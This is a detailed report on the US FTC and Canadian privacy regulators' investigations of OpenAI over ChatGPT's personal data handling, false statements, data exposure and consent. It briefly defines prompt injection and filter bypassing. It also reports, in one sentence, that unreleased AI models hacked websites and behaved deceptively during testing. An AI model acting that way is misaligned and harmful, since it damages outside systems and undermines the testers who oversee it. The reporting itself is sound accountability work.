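# The US and Canadian investigations of OpenAI over ChatGPT

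## The regulators and their powers

In 2023, regulators in the United States and Canada began separate investigations of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, over its handling of personal data and the chatbot's false statements about people. The Canadian investigation ended on 6 May 2026, when four privacy regulators published a joint report, *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026), finding that OpenAI had broken federal and provincial privacy law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has published no outcome of its 2023 inquiry. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the agency had sent OpenAI new demands.

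### The G7 roundtable

The FTC and Canada's federal regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner (OPC), both sit on the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities Roundtable. This yearly meeting of privacy enforcers from the seven G7 countries and the European Union began in 2021, according to *Membership and outcomes* (2026) by CNIL, the French member. Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom send their own data protection authorities. The EU has two seats, held by the chair of the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, according to the member list of the German authority, BfDI. The OPC hosted the 2025 meeting. CNIL announced in *Emerging technologies and the protection of children* that the FTC will chair the 2027 meeting.

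The roundtable coordinates but does not investigate. CNIL (2026) lists its aims as exchanging information, bringing the heads of the authorities together, and seeking common positions "as far as possible". The FTC and Japan's regulator jointly chair its working group on enforcement, but CNIL's *Overview* (2026) describes the group's work as sharing practices, comparing priorities and encouraging cooperation agreements. A single authority investigates each case, or a few decide to do so jointly, as the OPC and the British regulator did with a data breach at the genetic testing company 23andMe.

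That example comes from the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Promoting Enforcement Cooperation* (2024), in which the members write that they "each set their own enforcement priorities". The paper lists their work on AI, including the Canadian and Italian investigations of OpenAI. For the FTC, it lists only cases that the agency had itself made public, against companies such as Amazon and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. It does not list the FTC's inquiry into OpenAI, although that inquiry was by then more than a year old.

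The group's main contribution on ChatGPT was a joint statement from its meeting in Tokyo on 21 June 2023, which the OPC announced the next day in *G7 data protection and privacy authorities issue a joint statement* (2023). The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement on Generative AI* (2023) stated that "current law applies to generative AI products and uses", even while governments were still drafting laws specific to AI. The statement is not binding, but the FTC and the OPC both endorsed it.

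The authorities then set out the risks they saw. They asked what legal authority a company has to process personal information in the training data, in users' conversations with the tool, and in the text it generates. They were worried about attacks that extract personal information from a trained model, and about inaccurate or discriminatory output. They also wanted people to be able to see, correct and erase their information, and companies to collect only what a given task requires. Most of these concerns reappear in the Canadian regulators' questions to OpenAI.

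The members were vaguer about their own activity. They mentioned Italy's temporary suspension of a generative AI service, without naming ChatGPT or OpenAI. They also said that members had issued a regulatory notice and were investigating under their own laws, exchanging information about possible enforcement through a task force, publishing guidance, and supporting AI projects through regulatory sandboxes (trial schemes under a regulator's supervision).

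### What the FTC can demand and seek

The FTC, a consumer protection and competition agency, fills the role of privacy regulator in the United States because the country has no general federal privacy law and therefore no federal authority dedicated to enforcing one. It relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A company can violate Section 5 by misleading people about what it does with their data or by harming them through careless handling of it. The FTC also enforces some narrower statutes, such as the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act.

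Under Canadian law, a regulator can ask directly whether a company had people's consent to collect their information. Section 5 of the FTC Act contains no general consent requirement, so the FTC has to show that a company's practices were deceptive or unfair, and each has its own legal test.

The FTC has broad power to investigate. By statute, it may "prosecute any inquiry necessary to its duties" (quoted in FTC, 2025). Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the only compulsory instrument it can use to investigate unfair or deceptive practices under Section 5 is the civil investigative demand (CID). A CID is an order to answer questions and hand over documents before any lawsuit, and it is not an accusation. If the company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. News outlets often call a CID a "subpoena", as CBS News did in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic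 and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

Investigations at this stage are generally non-public, according to the FTC's *A Brief Overview of the Federal Trade Commission* (2002), which probably explains the gap in the G7 list of 2024. Three years of silence about the OpenAI inquiry is therefore weak evidence of whether it is still open, since the agency can continue or drop a case without telling the public.

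If the FTC finds a violation, it can settle with the company or bring a case. The FTC describes the available relief as injunctions, restitution for consumers and, "in some instances", civil penalties. A first violation of Section 5 ordinarily brings no fine. Penalties mostly follow violations of a statute that provides for them or of an earlier FTC order. The US Justice Department's 2024 lawsuit against TikTok, which followed an FTC investigation, alleges both kinds of violation, citing a children's privacy law and a 2019 consent order. A settlement in which OpenAI paid nothing could therefore still lead to penalties later if OpenAI broke its terms.

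The remedies in past privacy cases go well beyond money. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities note a $275 million penalty against the video game maker Epic Games and an order for stronger default privacy settings for children and teenagers. The FTC banned the online therapy service BetterHelp from sharing data with Facebook for advertising. It also ordered Rite Aid and the photo app company Everalbum to delete algorithms, because the companies had either trained them on illegally obtained data or used them in a discriminatory way. A company like OpenAI has most reason to fear deletion, since the trained model is its product. But deleting a photo app's facial recognition software is a far smaller step than deleting a large language model, and Everalbum agreed to its order in a settlement, so the case is weak evidence of what a court would impose on OpenAI over its objections.

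### What the Canadian regulators can do

The OPC has strong powers to gather evidence but limited power to act on what it finds. It enforces a general privacy law, the Government of Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000), or PIPEDA. Like a superior court, the Privacy Commissioner can summon witnesses, take evidence under oath and compel the production of records. The Commissioner can also enter business premises. An investigation ends in a report of findings and recommendations. Under the Act, the report should be ready within a year, but the one on OpenAI took three years.

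Under PIPEDA, the Commissioner cannot issue orders or fines. The Act's only fines, up to C$100,000, are for offences listed in section 28, such as obstructing an investigation or knowingly failing to report a data breach. Collecting personal information without consent is not a listed offence. When a member of a parliamentary committee asked what would happen if a company missed a deadline, Philippe Dufresne, the current Commissioner, replied, "I don't have order-making powers", and added that the office has to count on collaboration, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. In June 2026, the social media company X Corp. and its AI affiliate xAI refused one of Dufresne's recommendations, and he responded by calling for the power to issue orders, according to The Wire Report's *Privacy Commissioner calls for order-issuing powers after X refuses recommendation* (2026).

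Forcing a company to change requires an application to the Federal Court. Section 14 of PIPEDA lets a complainant apply for a hearing within one year after the Commissioner sends the report. Section 15 lets the Commissioner apply too, but only over a complaint that the Commissioner did not initiate. The OPC began with one person's complaint against OpenAI in April 2023, then closed it in May and initiated its own, so section 15 seems to be unavailable. The Commissioner can probably apply under section 14 instead. That section covers complaints that the Commissioner initiated, and the Act's provision on compliance agreements (negotiated settlements in which the Commissioner gives up going to court) refers to applications by the Commissioner "under subsection 14(1)", which makes little sense unless the Commissioner can apply as the complainant. On this reading, the OPC could take OpenAI to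 court until about May 2027, or later with the court's permission.

According to the OPC's guide *How to apply for a Federal Court hearing under PIPEDA*, the judge takes a fresh look at the evidence, and the applicant has to prove that the company broke the law. A hearing would therefore not be an appeal from the joint report. The judge can then order the company to correct its practices and publish a notice of the corrections, and can award damages to the complainant. The process can take years. The OPC reported on Facebook's privacy practices in 2019 and won in the Federal Court of Appeal in 2024, after which Facebook went to the Supreme Court of Canada. While that challenge was pending, Dufresne told MLex, a regulatory news service, that he expected negotiations over the remedy to follow a win.

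The provincial regulators have stronger powers. Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta have their own privacy laws for businesses, and their regulators can issue binding orders. Quebec's Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI) can also impose penalties itself, of up to C$10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. In British Columbia and Alberta, fines require a prosecution. Quebec's penalties took effect only in September 2023, after OpenAI had trained and released the two models that the regulators examined, so the company could argue that the penalties do not apply to the original collection of data. None of the three provincial regulators issued an order in the joint report, though the CAI left open the possibility of issuing one.

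The federal regulator's lack of power to fine may be temporary. On 15 June 2026 the Government of Canada (2026) tabled a new privacy law, Bill C-36, arguing that the current law predates AI at scale. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the bill would allow penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and up to C$25 million or 5% for certain offences, on the same basis. It would also move privacy oversight of the private sector from the OPC, which investigated OpenAI without the power to fine, to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission that would have that power. Rijo (2026) reported in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* that the bill was still before Parliament in September 2026.

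### ChatGPT's training and the first eight months

The models at issue in Canada are GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which ran ChatGPT when the investigation began. OpenAI trained both in two stages. In the first, pre-training, OpenAI broke trillions of words of text into tokens (words or pieces of words, converted to numbers), and the model learned to predict the next token by adjusting a huge set of numerical weights. More than 99% of this text came from publicly accessible web pages, which anyone can read without a login or payment. According to the joint report, OpenAI gets these pages from existing collections such as Common Crawl, a large archive of the web, and with its own crawler, GPTBot. It licensed the rest of the text from media outlets and other suppliers. In the second stage, fine-tuning, human trainers wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's attempts from best to worst, and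 OpenAI adjusted the weights towards the answers they preferred. It also used a portion of users' chats at this stage, after separating them from the users' accounts and filtering out identifiers. Personal data could enter at either stage, because a web page might name somebody who had never heard of OpenAI, and a user might type in their own or someone else's medical problem.

The events that led to the two investigations took less than eight months:

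- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5.
- **March 2023:** OpenAI introduces GPT-4.
- **Spring 2023:** Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily blocks ChatGPT over a possible breach of EU privacy law, and lifts the block after OpenAI improves its transparency and people's control over their data.
- **April 2023:** The OPC opens an investigation after a complaint that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed the complainant's personal information without consent.
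- **May 2023:** The OPC closes that complaint and begins a broader joint investigation with the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta.
- **21 June 2023:** The G7 authorities issue their statement on generative AI.
- **July 2023:** The FTC's inquiry becomes public when the press obtains the CID that the agency had sent to OpenAI.

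## The US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC's unannounced inquiry into OpenAI became public on 13 July 2023, when the Washington Post published a leaked, partly redacted copy of the civil investigative demand (CID). Gizmodo reported that the document was 20 pages long and that the FTC wanted records going back to 1 June 2020. The law firm Mintz, in *The FTC's Investigation of OpenAI*, counted 49 questions and 17 categories of documents.

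The FTC investigated whether OpenAI had engaged in "unfair or deceptive privacy or data security practices", and whether it had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices that put consumers at risk of harm, "including reputational harm". According to another law firm, Alston & Bird, the agency would also consider whether seeking money from OpenAI was in the public interest.

### What the FTC asked

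The FTC asked many questions about training, including what data OpenAI had used, whether it had scraped the data from websites or bought it, how it had vetted the data, and what it had done to remove personal information. ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* suggests a legal theory behind these questions. The FTC could argue that training a model on a social network post is unfair because the person posted it for a different purpose. This argument would resemble the Canadian question about consent. But the law firm inferred the theory from the questions, and the FTC has not confirmed it.

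The FTC also asked what information OpenAI collected from its users, how long it kept the information, and when it refused requests to delete it. Other questions covered the interface that lets outside companies build on OpenAI's models, plugins, and "prompt injection," an attack in which someone writes text that gets a model to ignore its instructions.

The FTC asked OpenAI for complaints that its models had made "false, misleading, disparaging, or harmful" claims about real people, and for its procedures for handling them. It also asked how the company tested for such output and tried to prevent it, how it decided whether someone was a public figure, and whether the model treated public figures differently. US defamation law draws a similar distinction, making it harder for public figures to win a case.

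A broader set of questions drew on the GPT-4 System Card, OpenAI's report on the model's risks. The FTC asked for complaints about the problems OpenAI had listed there, including invented facts, bias, disinformation and help with weapons. The law firm ArentFox Schiff thought the agency was partly educating itself about a new technology. The answers could also have become evidence if they contradicted what OpenAI had told the public.

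The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, had asked for an investigation months earlier. Its *In the Matter of OPEN AI* (2023) describes the 46-page complaint it filed on 30 March 2023, in which it called GPT-4 "biased, deceptive, and a risk to privacy and public safety" and asked the FTC to halt further commercial releases of GPT models until OpenAI had safeguards in place. By 18 May the FTC had not acknowledged the complaint, so a CAIDP fellow raised it at one of the agency's public meetings. On 10 July the group filed a supplement describing investigations in other countries, including Italy and Canada.

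The CID became public three days later, and CAIDP presented the inquiry as a response to its complaint. The March filing may well have helped prompt the inquiry, since the two raised many of the same issues. The July supplement is very unlikely to have done so, because the FTC would have had only three days to prepare a demand of that length. Some of the overlap, though, exists because CAIDP and the FTC both relied on OpenAI's published list of risks.

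### The March 2023 data exposure

The FTC asked specifically about an incident on 20 March 2023 in which ChatGPT showed some users other people's information. OpenAI explained the cause in *March 20 ChatGPT outage*. The company kept users' information in a cache so that its servers didn't have to query the main database for every request. The servers shared a pool of connections to this cache. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before receiving the answer, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it.

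Usually the mismatch caused an error. But sometimes the leftover data was the type the next request expected, and one user saw another user's information. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that day, OpenAI changed its server in a way that caused a spike in cancelled requests.

The bug let some users see the titles of other people's chats, and possibly the first message of a new conversation. It may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active during a nine-hour window. These details included names, email and payment addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of credit cards, but not full card numbers. OpenAI believed very few people's details had reached anyone else. To see them, another subscriber had to open a misdirected confirmation email or visit a particular account page during those hours. The company fixed the bug,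 notified the affected users and apologised.

All of these figures come from OpenAI. The FTC asked how many people were affected, what kinds of information were exposed and how the company responded, but the answers have never become public. ArentFox Schiff and Alston & Bird both date the incident to March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT existed, perhaps because they copied an error in the CID.

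### Applying Section 5 to a false accusation

The FTC has brought scores of data security cases, but it has much less experience with false statements a chatbot makes about a person. To act against such a statement, the agency would have to show that it meets one of the two tests under Section 5.

To be deceptive under the FTC's test, a company's statement or omission must be likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably. According to the FTC's guidance on advertising, it must also be material, meaning important to a consumer's decision to buy or use the product. The FTC's policy statement on deception extends the test to practices, such as failing to perform a promised service.

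Under the FTC Act, as quoted in *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* (2024), a practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits to consumers or competition. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC wrote that substantial injury usually involves money, though health and safety risks can qualify. Speculative harm does not count and emotional harm ordinarily does not, but a small harm to many people can be enough.

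In a hypothetical case, a landlord asks ChatGPT about Ana Torres, who has applied to rent a flat. ChatGPT falsely says that Torres committed fraud, and the landlord turns her down.

Unfairness is the more natural charge, and ArentFox Schiff thought the FTC's questions about false statements were aimed at an unfairness claim. Losing a flat over a false accusation is a concrete injury, but embarrassment alone probably wouldn't be enough. The FTC also has to challenge a practice rather than a single wrong answer, so it would need evidence of a pattern, which is presumably why it asked for complaints. It might argue that OpenAI offered a chatbot prone to inventing accusations without testing it properly or giving people a way to correct them.

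Torres could not have avoided the injury, because she took no part in the conversation and may never learn of it. OpenAI might reply that she is not one of its consumers, but the FTC has read the term more broadly elsewhere. It sued the data broker Kochava for unfairly selling the location data of people who had no direct dealings with the company.

The case would probably depend on whether the benefits of the practice the FTC challenged outweighed the harm. If the FTC objected to the release of ChatGPT as a whole, OpenAI could point to the chatbot's usefulness to millions of people. The agency also has to consider the burdens a remedy would impose. It would have a stronger case if it objected to a missing safeguard, such as a process for blocking a false claim after somebody reports it. Consumers may benefit very little from not having that safeguard, unless the only workable version also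 blocks many accurate answers.

A deception charge would concern whether OpenAI misled the landlord rather than what ChatGPT said about Torres, because that answer is not in itself a claim by OpenAI about its product. The FTC would have to show that OpenAI led users to expect more accuracy than ChatGPT could deliver, and warnings that answers may be wrong would weaken its case. This explains why the agency asked for advertisements and for what they conveyed about the models' accuracy and reliability.

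The FTC's current leadership would probably not bring the case on these facts alone. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which an AI company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts its system's output for undisclosed ideological purposes. But the agency attributed hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) to limits of technology and resources, and concluded that they do not "by themselves" raise concerns under Section 5, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026). Under that wording, the FTC could still bring a case if OpenAI had also made false promises about accuracy.

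### The dispute over the FTC's authority

Supporters of the inquiry can argue that Congress made Section 5 general on purpose. The FTC said in its 1980 statement that legislators thought any list of unfair practices would quickly become outdated or leave loopholes. On this view, the agency does not need a law about AI to investigate an AI company. The G7 authorities had reached a similar conclusion about existing privacy law in June 2023.

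Mintz cites an earlier case over reputational harm, in which the drug company Eli Lilly allegedly disclosed the email addresses of more than six hundred people using Prozac. The precedent is limited because that case involved true information that customers had entrusted to the company, while a chatbot can make up an accusation against a stranger.

Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to the inquiry in a letter to the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, on 11 September 2023. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2023) published, he accepted that the FTC could act against unfair or deceptive practices. But he argued that Congress had given it no explicit authority to police AI, and that it had traditionally gone after harmful uses of a product rather than its design. He compared the inquiry to regulating the design of mobile phones in order to enforce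 the do-not-call registry, the list of people who have opted out of telemarketing.

Cruz also argued that the FTC lacked grounds for the CID. He said the law requires a "reason to believe" that a company has evidence of an unfair or deceptive practice, but he asked the FTC to document its reason to believe that OpenAI had violated Section 5, which is a higher bar. An investigator often needs the evidence to find out whether there was a violation. OpenAI had also disclosed the data exposure itself, so the FTC had more than speculation to support at least that part of the inquiry.

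Cruz's free speech objection is stronger. He argued that the FTC was moving towards regulating constitutionally protected speech by asking about training data, "disinformation" and "harms of representation". He also objected to questions about users who had bypassed ChatGPT's filters because he saw such questions as a form of surveillance. An agency would face serious constitutional problems if it decided which political claims a chatbot may repeat. The free speech objection is weaker for questions about a false accusation of fraud, since US law already allows people to sue over damaging falsehoods, and it barely applies to questions about leaked payment details.

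The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the Republican-led FTC's 2026 proposal on similar grounds, so the objection is not limited to one party. EFF (2026) argued that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the agency the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that it exceeded the agency's authority under Section 5.

OpenAI did not make this argument in its first public response. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained on Twitter that the request had started with a leak, which "does not help build trust". But he added that "we are confident we follow the law" and promised to work with the FTC, according to The National's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman disappointed by leak disclosing FTC's ChatGPT probe* (2023).

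### Whether the inquiry is still open

No closing letter, settlement or complaint from the 2023 inquiry has become public. Many FTC investigations end without enforcement, and ArentFox Schiff notes that the agency publishes closing letters only sometimes, so the FTC may have closed the inquiry without announcing it or may still be pursuing it. CAIDP pressed the FTC again in November 2023 with a filing that asked for an order against OpenAI. Another advocacy group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, filed a complaint about the company in October 2024 (EPIC, 2024).

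Freedom of information requests have not settled the matter. In November 2023, Heeter asked the FTC for complaints and investigation reports about OpenAI's security (*OpenAI Security Practices*, 2023). In March 2025, Wayne asked for the investigative file (*FTC Investigation of OpenAI*, 2025) but described the inquiry as one into "anticompetitive practices", whereas the 2023 CID was about consumer protection. The FTC repeated Wayne's description when it acknowledged the request, but that does not confirm that an investigation into anticompetitive practices existed. Even if the agency replied that it had no records of one, that would reveal little about the consumer protection inquiry.

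The change of administration gave the FTC a reason to drop the case. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called for a review of all FTC investigations begun under President Biden to ensure that they did not rest on legal theories that unduly burden AI innovation. That includes the OpenAI inquiry, and reviewers could obviously object to the idea that a chatbot's mistakes could be an unfair practice. But the FTC can also narrow an investigation or leave it unchanged after a review, and it has not disclosed what it did with this one.

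In September 2025 the FTC ordered OpenAI and six other companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions and their effects on children and teenagers. The FTC used its power to study an industry, which does not require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law, so the study does not show whether the 2023 inquiry continued.

### The October 2026 demands

On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed that the agency had a new investigation into the dangers of leading AI companies' technology, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The confirmation followed several incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively during testing.

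The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic on 14 October. Each was more than 50 pages long, over twice the length of the 2023 document. Curi, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News but declined to comment further. OpenAI again promised to cooperate, telling reporters that it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

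On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An agency spokesperson told Curi (2026) that individuals at other AI companies had also received such demands (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The spokesperson did not name the companies, so it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI received one.

Neither Curi nor Stanciuc connects these demands to the 2023 inquiry. CBS News reported that the FTC launched the current investigation in summer 2026, which suggests a separate case. The two overlap, since the agency asked about privacy, security and marketing both times. The FTC could use the new investigation to examine how OpenAI handles personal data, whatever became of the old one.

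## Canada: training ChatGPT on personal data from the web

### How the regulators built the case

On 4 April 2023, the OPC announced that it was investigating the original complaint against OpenAI, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *AI Innovation Meets Privacy Regulation*. A month later, it replaced that investigation with the joint one because it considered generative AI relevant to all Canadians. Each of the four regulators applied its own law, but they worked together to pool expertise and avoid duplicating work.

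The Canadian regulators examined only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, leaving out later models, OpenAI's image and video generators, and products that other companies build with its models. OpenAI had retired both models by the time the regulators published their findings, so it matters whether the findings apply to the current ChatGPT. In the joint report, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners wrote that the findings "may still be relevant" to models developed in a similar way. *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia, 2026), a summary by all four regulators, omits that condition and says the findings "are still relevant".

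Most of the evidence came from OpenAI. Its lawyers sent long written answers, and investigators interviewed several employees in San Francisco, in Gatineau and online. Between November 2023 and May 2024, the investigators also tested ChatGPT in the OPC's laboratory as an ordinary user would. They created accounts, looked for warnings about accuracy, exported their data and tried to find out whom OpenAI treated as a public figure. They cited news articles and academic studies for context but did not rely on them for their findings.

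OpenAI refused to let the regulators examine its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational concerns, so they could not check directly how well its filters worked. OpenAI acknowledged that the training data included personal information, but the regulators had to infer how sensitive that information was from the kinds of websites OpenAI had used.

The regulators then sent OpenAI a preliminary report. The company responded on 2 September 2025, arguing that it already complied with the law in most respects. It also told the regulators about several new safeguards, including a tool that masks personal details in training data, which became central to the case.

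### Whether Canadian law applied

OpenAI argued that Canadian privacy law did not cover anything it had done before 30 November 2022, when it released ChatGPT, because it had no office or employees in Canada until then. This mattered because OpenAI had collected the data for GPT-3.5 and trained the model by that date.

PIPEDA applies to a foreign company that has a "real and substantial connection" to Canada, and the Federal Court has held that a company operating through a website does not need a physical presence there. The regulators found that OpenAI had such a connection before it launched ChatGPT, because it had used information about people in Canada to build a product that it went on to sell there. They added that OpenAI had kept the datasets and was still training models on them. That is a good reason to apply Canadian law to what OpenAI does with the data now, but a weaker reason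 to apply it to the original collection. To cover the collection, the regulators had to treat building and selling ChatGPT as one commercial activity.

OpenAI also argued that the laws do not apply to answers that people generate for personal or domestic use. The regulators replied that this exemption protects individuals, whereas OpenAI is a business with several hundred thousand paying subscribers in Canada.

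OpenAI also objected that British Columbia's regulator and the OPC could not both investigate, because the province's privacy law does not apply where the federal law, PIPEDA, does. But a federal order exempts organisations from PIPEDA for what they do within British Columbia, and the regulators read the two laws as designed to work together. The province's Court of Appeal had recently upheld the BC regulator's role in a joint investigation of the facial recognition company Clearview AI. Clearview was seeking permission to appeal to the Supreme Court of Canada when the joint report on OpenAI came out.

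Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, was not surprised by any of this. She wrote in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* (2026) that courts had supported the regulators against such challenges before, and she found it disappointing that large American companies keep raising them.

### A legitimate purpose but too much data

Under PIPEDA, a company may collect personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, and the provinces have similar rules. The OPC looks at how sensitive the information is, whether the company has a legitimate need for it, and whether collecting it meets that need. It also asks whether a less intrusive method would work as well at a similar cost, and whether the loss of privacy is in proportion to the benefits.

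All four regulators accepted that building a chatbot is a legitimate purpose, that ChatGPT is generally good at handling language, and that OpenAI's use of chats for training was proportionate. But they found that the company had collected too much personal information from websites and licensed sources.

Common Crawl, one of OpenAI's sources, holds more than 250 billion web pages gathered over 17 years, though OpenAI used only selected parts. Before training, OpenAI removed duplicates, pirated material, adult sites and, for GPT-4, sites that compile personal details about people. It did not screen out social media or children's websites, and the regulators thought it had probably kept discussion forums too. They concluded that the data "necessarily included" medical and financial details, religious and political beliefs, and information about children. This inference is safe because trillions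 of words from such sources would almost certainly contain such information.

OpenAI argued that the personal information in its training data was incidental. It said it wanted a large and varied body of text, not facts about particular people, and did not index the data by name or build profiles. It also argued that a model needs some personal information to learn how such details fit into a sentence, and casual exchanges to learn how people talk. The regulators accepted that OpenAI had not exclusively sought personal information, but they did not consider such a large amount incidental.

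OpenAI's better argument was that no less intrusive method could produce a highly capable model. It cited Google's attempt to train a model with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model can learn from any one piece of data. Google's model, presented in September 2025, was about as useful as an ordinary model from five years earlier, and OpenAI noted that it took far more computing power to train.

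The regulators answered that since OpenAI now had a tool to mask personal details, it could have trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less intrusively "with innovation and forethought", at a comparable cost and with comparable results. This argument relies heavily on hindsight. A tool that OpenAI developed years later is weak evidence of what it could have built in 2022, and the regulators acknowledged that OpenAI may have faced technical hurdles.

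They could have made a stronger argument from their other findings. When OpenAI trained the two models, it was already running users' chats through another company's filter to remove identifiers, but it did nothing comparable with the web data. The filter missed many of them, and running it over trillions of words would have cost much more. Still, OpenAI clearly knew it could remove some personal details before training.

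OpenAI also said it knew of no case in which Canadian privacy commissioners had ruled against a company for using publicly accessible information for a proper purpose. The regulators cited the OPC's investigation of RateMDs, a website that publishes reviews of health practitioners. The OPC had accepted the reviews but objected to the site taking payment to remove them. That case shows that a company can pursue a proper purpose inappropriately, but it did not concern the amount of data collected, so the finding against OpenAI does seem to be the first of its kind.

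### What the masking tool can do

According to OpenAI, the tool finds details such as names and phone numbers in web pages and licensed data, and masks them before the model trains on the text. It uses context to distinguish private individuals from public figures and fictional characters. It might mask a politician's home address, for example, but leave the office address.

OpenAI tested the tool on a public benchmark of roughly 300,000 synthetic text samples in which the personal details are already labelled. After OpenAI fine-tuned it on a small part of the benchmark, the tool found 98 to 99% of the identifiers. At that rate, it would miss 10 to 20 million identifiers in a training set that contained a billion. It also sometimes masked harmless text, with a false positive rate of 3 to 6%.

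OpenAI ran a second test on 80,000 synthetic chat excerpts that professional annotators had labelled. The new tool found 25% more identifiers than OpenAI's previous filter for chats and produced over 96% fewer false positives.

OpenAI ran both tests itself, and the regulators relied on its results. The benchmark figures probably overstate how well the tool works, because OpenAI had fine-tuned it on samples from the same collection and real web pages are messier than synthetic text. Masking a name does not always hide a person's identity, since neighbours may still recognise them from their street, job and illness.

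The OPC nevertheless accepted that the tool, together with OpenAI's other safeguards, could significantly reduce the private information in future training data. It considered the problem of excessive collection conditionally resolved, and Quebec's regulator, the CAI, agreed.

### Consent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The regulators disagreed most over consent. Suppose a man writes on a public gardening forum that his neighbour, Louise Roy, has Parkinson's disease and can no longer look after her garden. OpenAI then collects the page and uses it in pre-training.

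All four regulators would have objected if OpenAI had used this post to train GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Joint guidelines from the federal, BC and Alberta regulators generally require a company to get express consent if the information is sensitive, if people would not reasonably expect the company to use it, or if a meaningful risk of significant harm remains. Louise's diagnosis is sensitive, and she had no reason to expect that an AI company would use it. She may not have known about the post.

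OpenAI argued that it had implied consent. It stressed the benefits of AI, its public privacy notices and people's ability to opt out, and said it was impossible to contact everyone whose information appears in the data. It also cited a 2025 Alberta court decision about Clearview AI, in which the judge wrote that people who post online without using privacy settings expect search engines to index their posts.

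The regulators replied that search engines help people find existing pages, while ChatGPT generated new text, some of it false. Some of the posts were decades old, and few people knew about this technology when OpenAI collected the data, so most people could not have opted out of training. Website owners could not block OpenAI's crawler either, because OpenAI launched the crawler and its opt-out only in August 2023, after collecting most of the data. The Alberta decision would do little to help OpenAI in Louise's case anyway, because she posted nothing.

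OpenAI would need consent even though anyone can read the forum. The three laws waive consent for "publicly available" information, but regulations limit this to certain sources, such as directories, registries and publications. Alberta also requires a reasonable basis to assume that the person provided the information. In the Clearview case, the Alberta court struck out part of the province's definition because it conflicted with freedom of expression, and an appeal was pending in May 2026. The regulators expected court rulings to affect how much information qualifies, but not to change their overall conclusion about OpenAI.

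OpenAI suggested the exemption might cover some of its licensed data, such as news articles. By OpenAI's figure, which the regulators could not verify, licensed data was a tiny share of the training text. The regulators expect the company to make sure its suppliers have people's consent or a valid exemption. Quebec's CAI considered OpenAI's current contracts with suppliers reasonable.

### The OPC's case for implied consent

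For later models, however, the OPC accepted that OpenAI may rely on implied consent if it has "significantly and meaningfully" reduced the risk to privacy. In Louise's case, the masking tool should remove her name before training. OpenAI has also trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, in case the tool misses her name. With these safeguards, OpenAI could use the post without asking her.

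The OPC argued that people are now more likely to expect companies to train AI on what they post, because they have heard of chatbots and see AI-generated summaries in search results. It cited a 2025 Supreme Court of Canada decision that the interpretation of a statute can evolve with technology. It also weighed privacy against freedom of expression and the needs of business, and considered OpenAI's promises to tell the public more about training. The OPC acknowledged that future datasets would probably still include posts about people who did not know the posts existed, but thought these might be a small part of the data.

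Scassa wrote that implied consent can be a convenient fiction but here "moves closer to fantasy". In her view, the OPC was using it as a substitute for "legitimate interests", a concept in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. A company that relies on legitimate interests does not need people's consent, but it has to show a good reason to use their data, and the regulation sets safeguards for them. Lyndsay Wasser, of the law firm McMillan, notes in *OpenAI Investigation Highlights the Need for Privacy Law Reform in Canada* that Canadian law gives businesses no such alternative to consent.

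Scassa is right about someone in Louise's position. The OPC gave good reasons to think the post is less likely to harm her and that she is more likely to have heard of AI training, but neither is a sign that she agreed to anything. The OPC's reasoning is more convincing for someone who posts about their own life in 2026.

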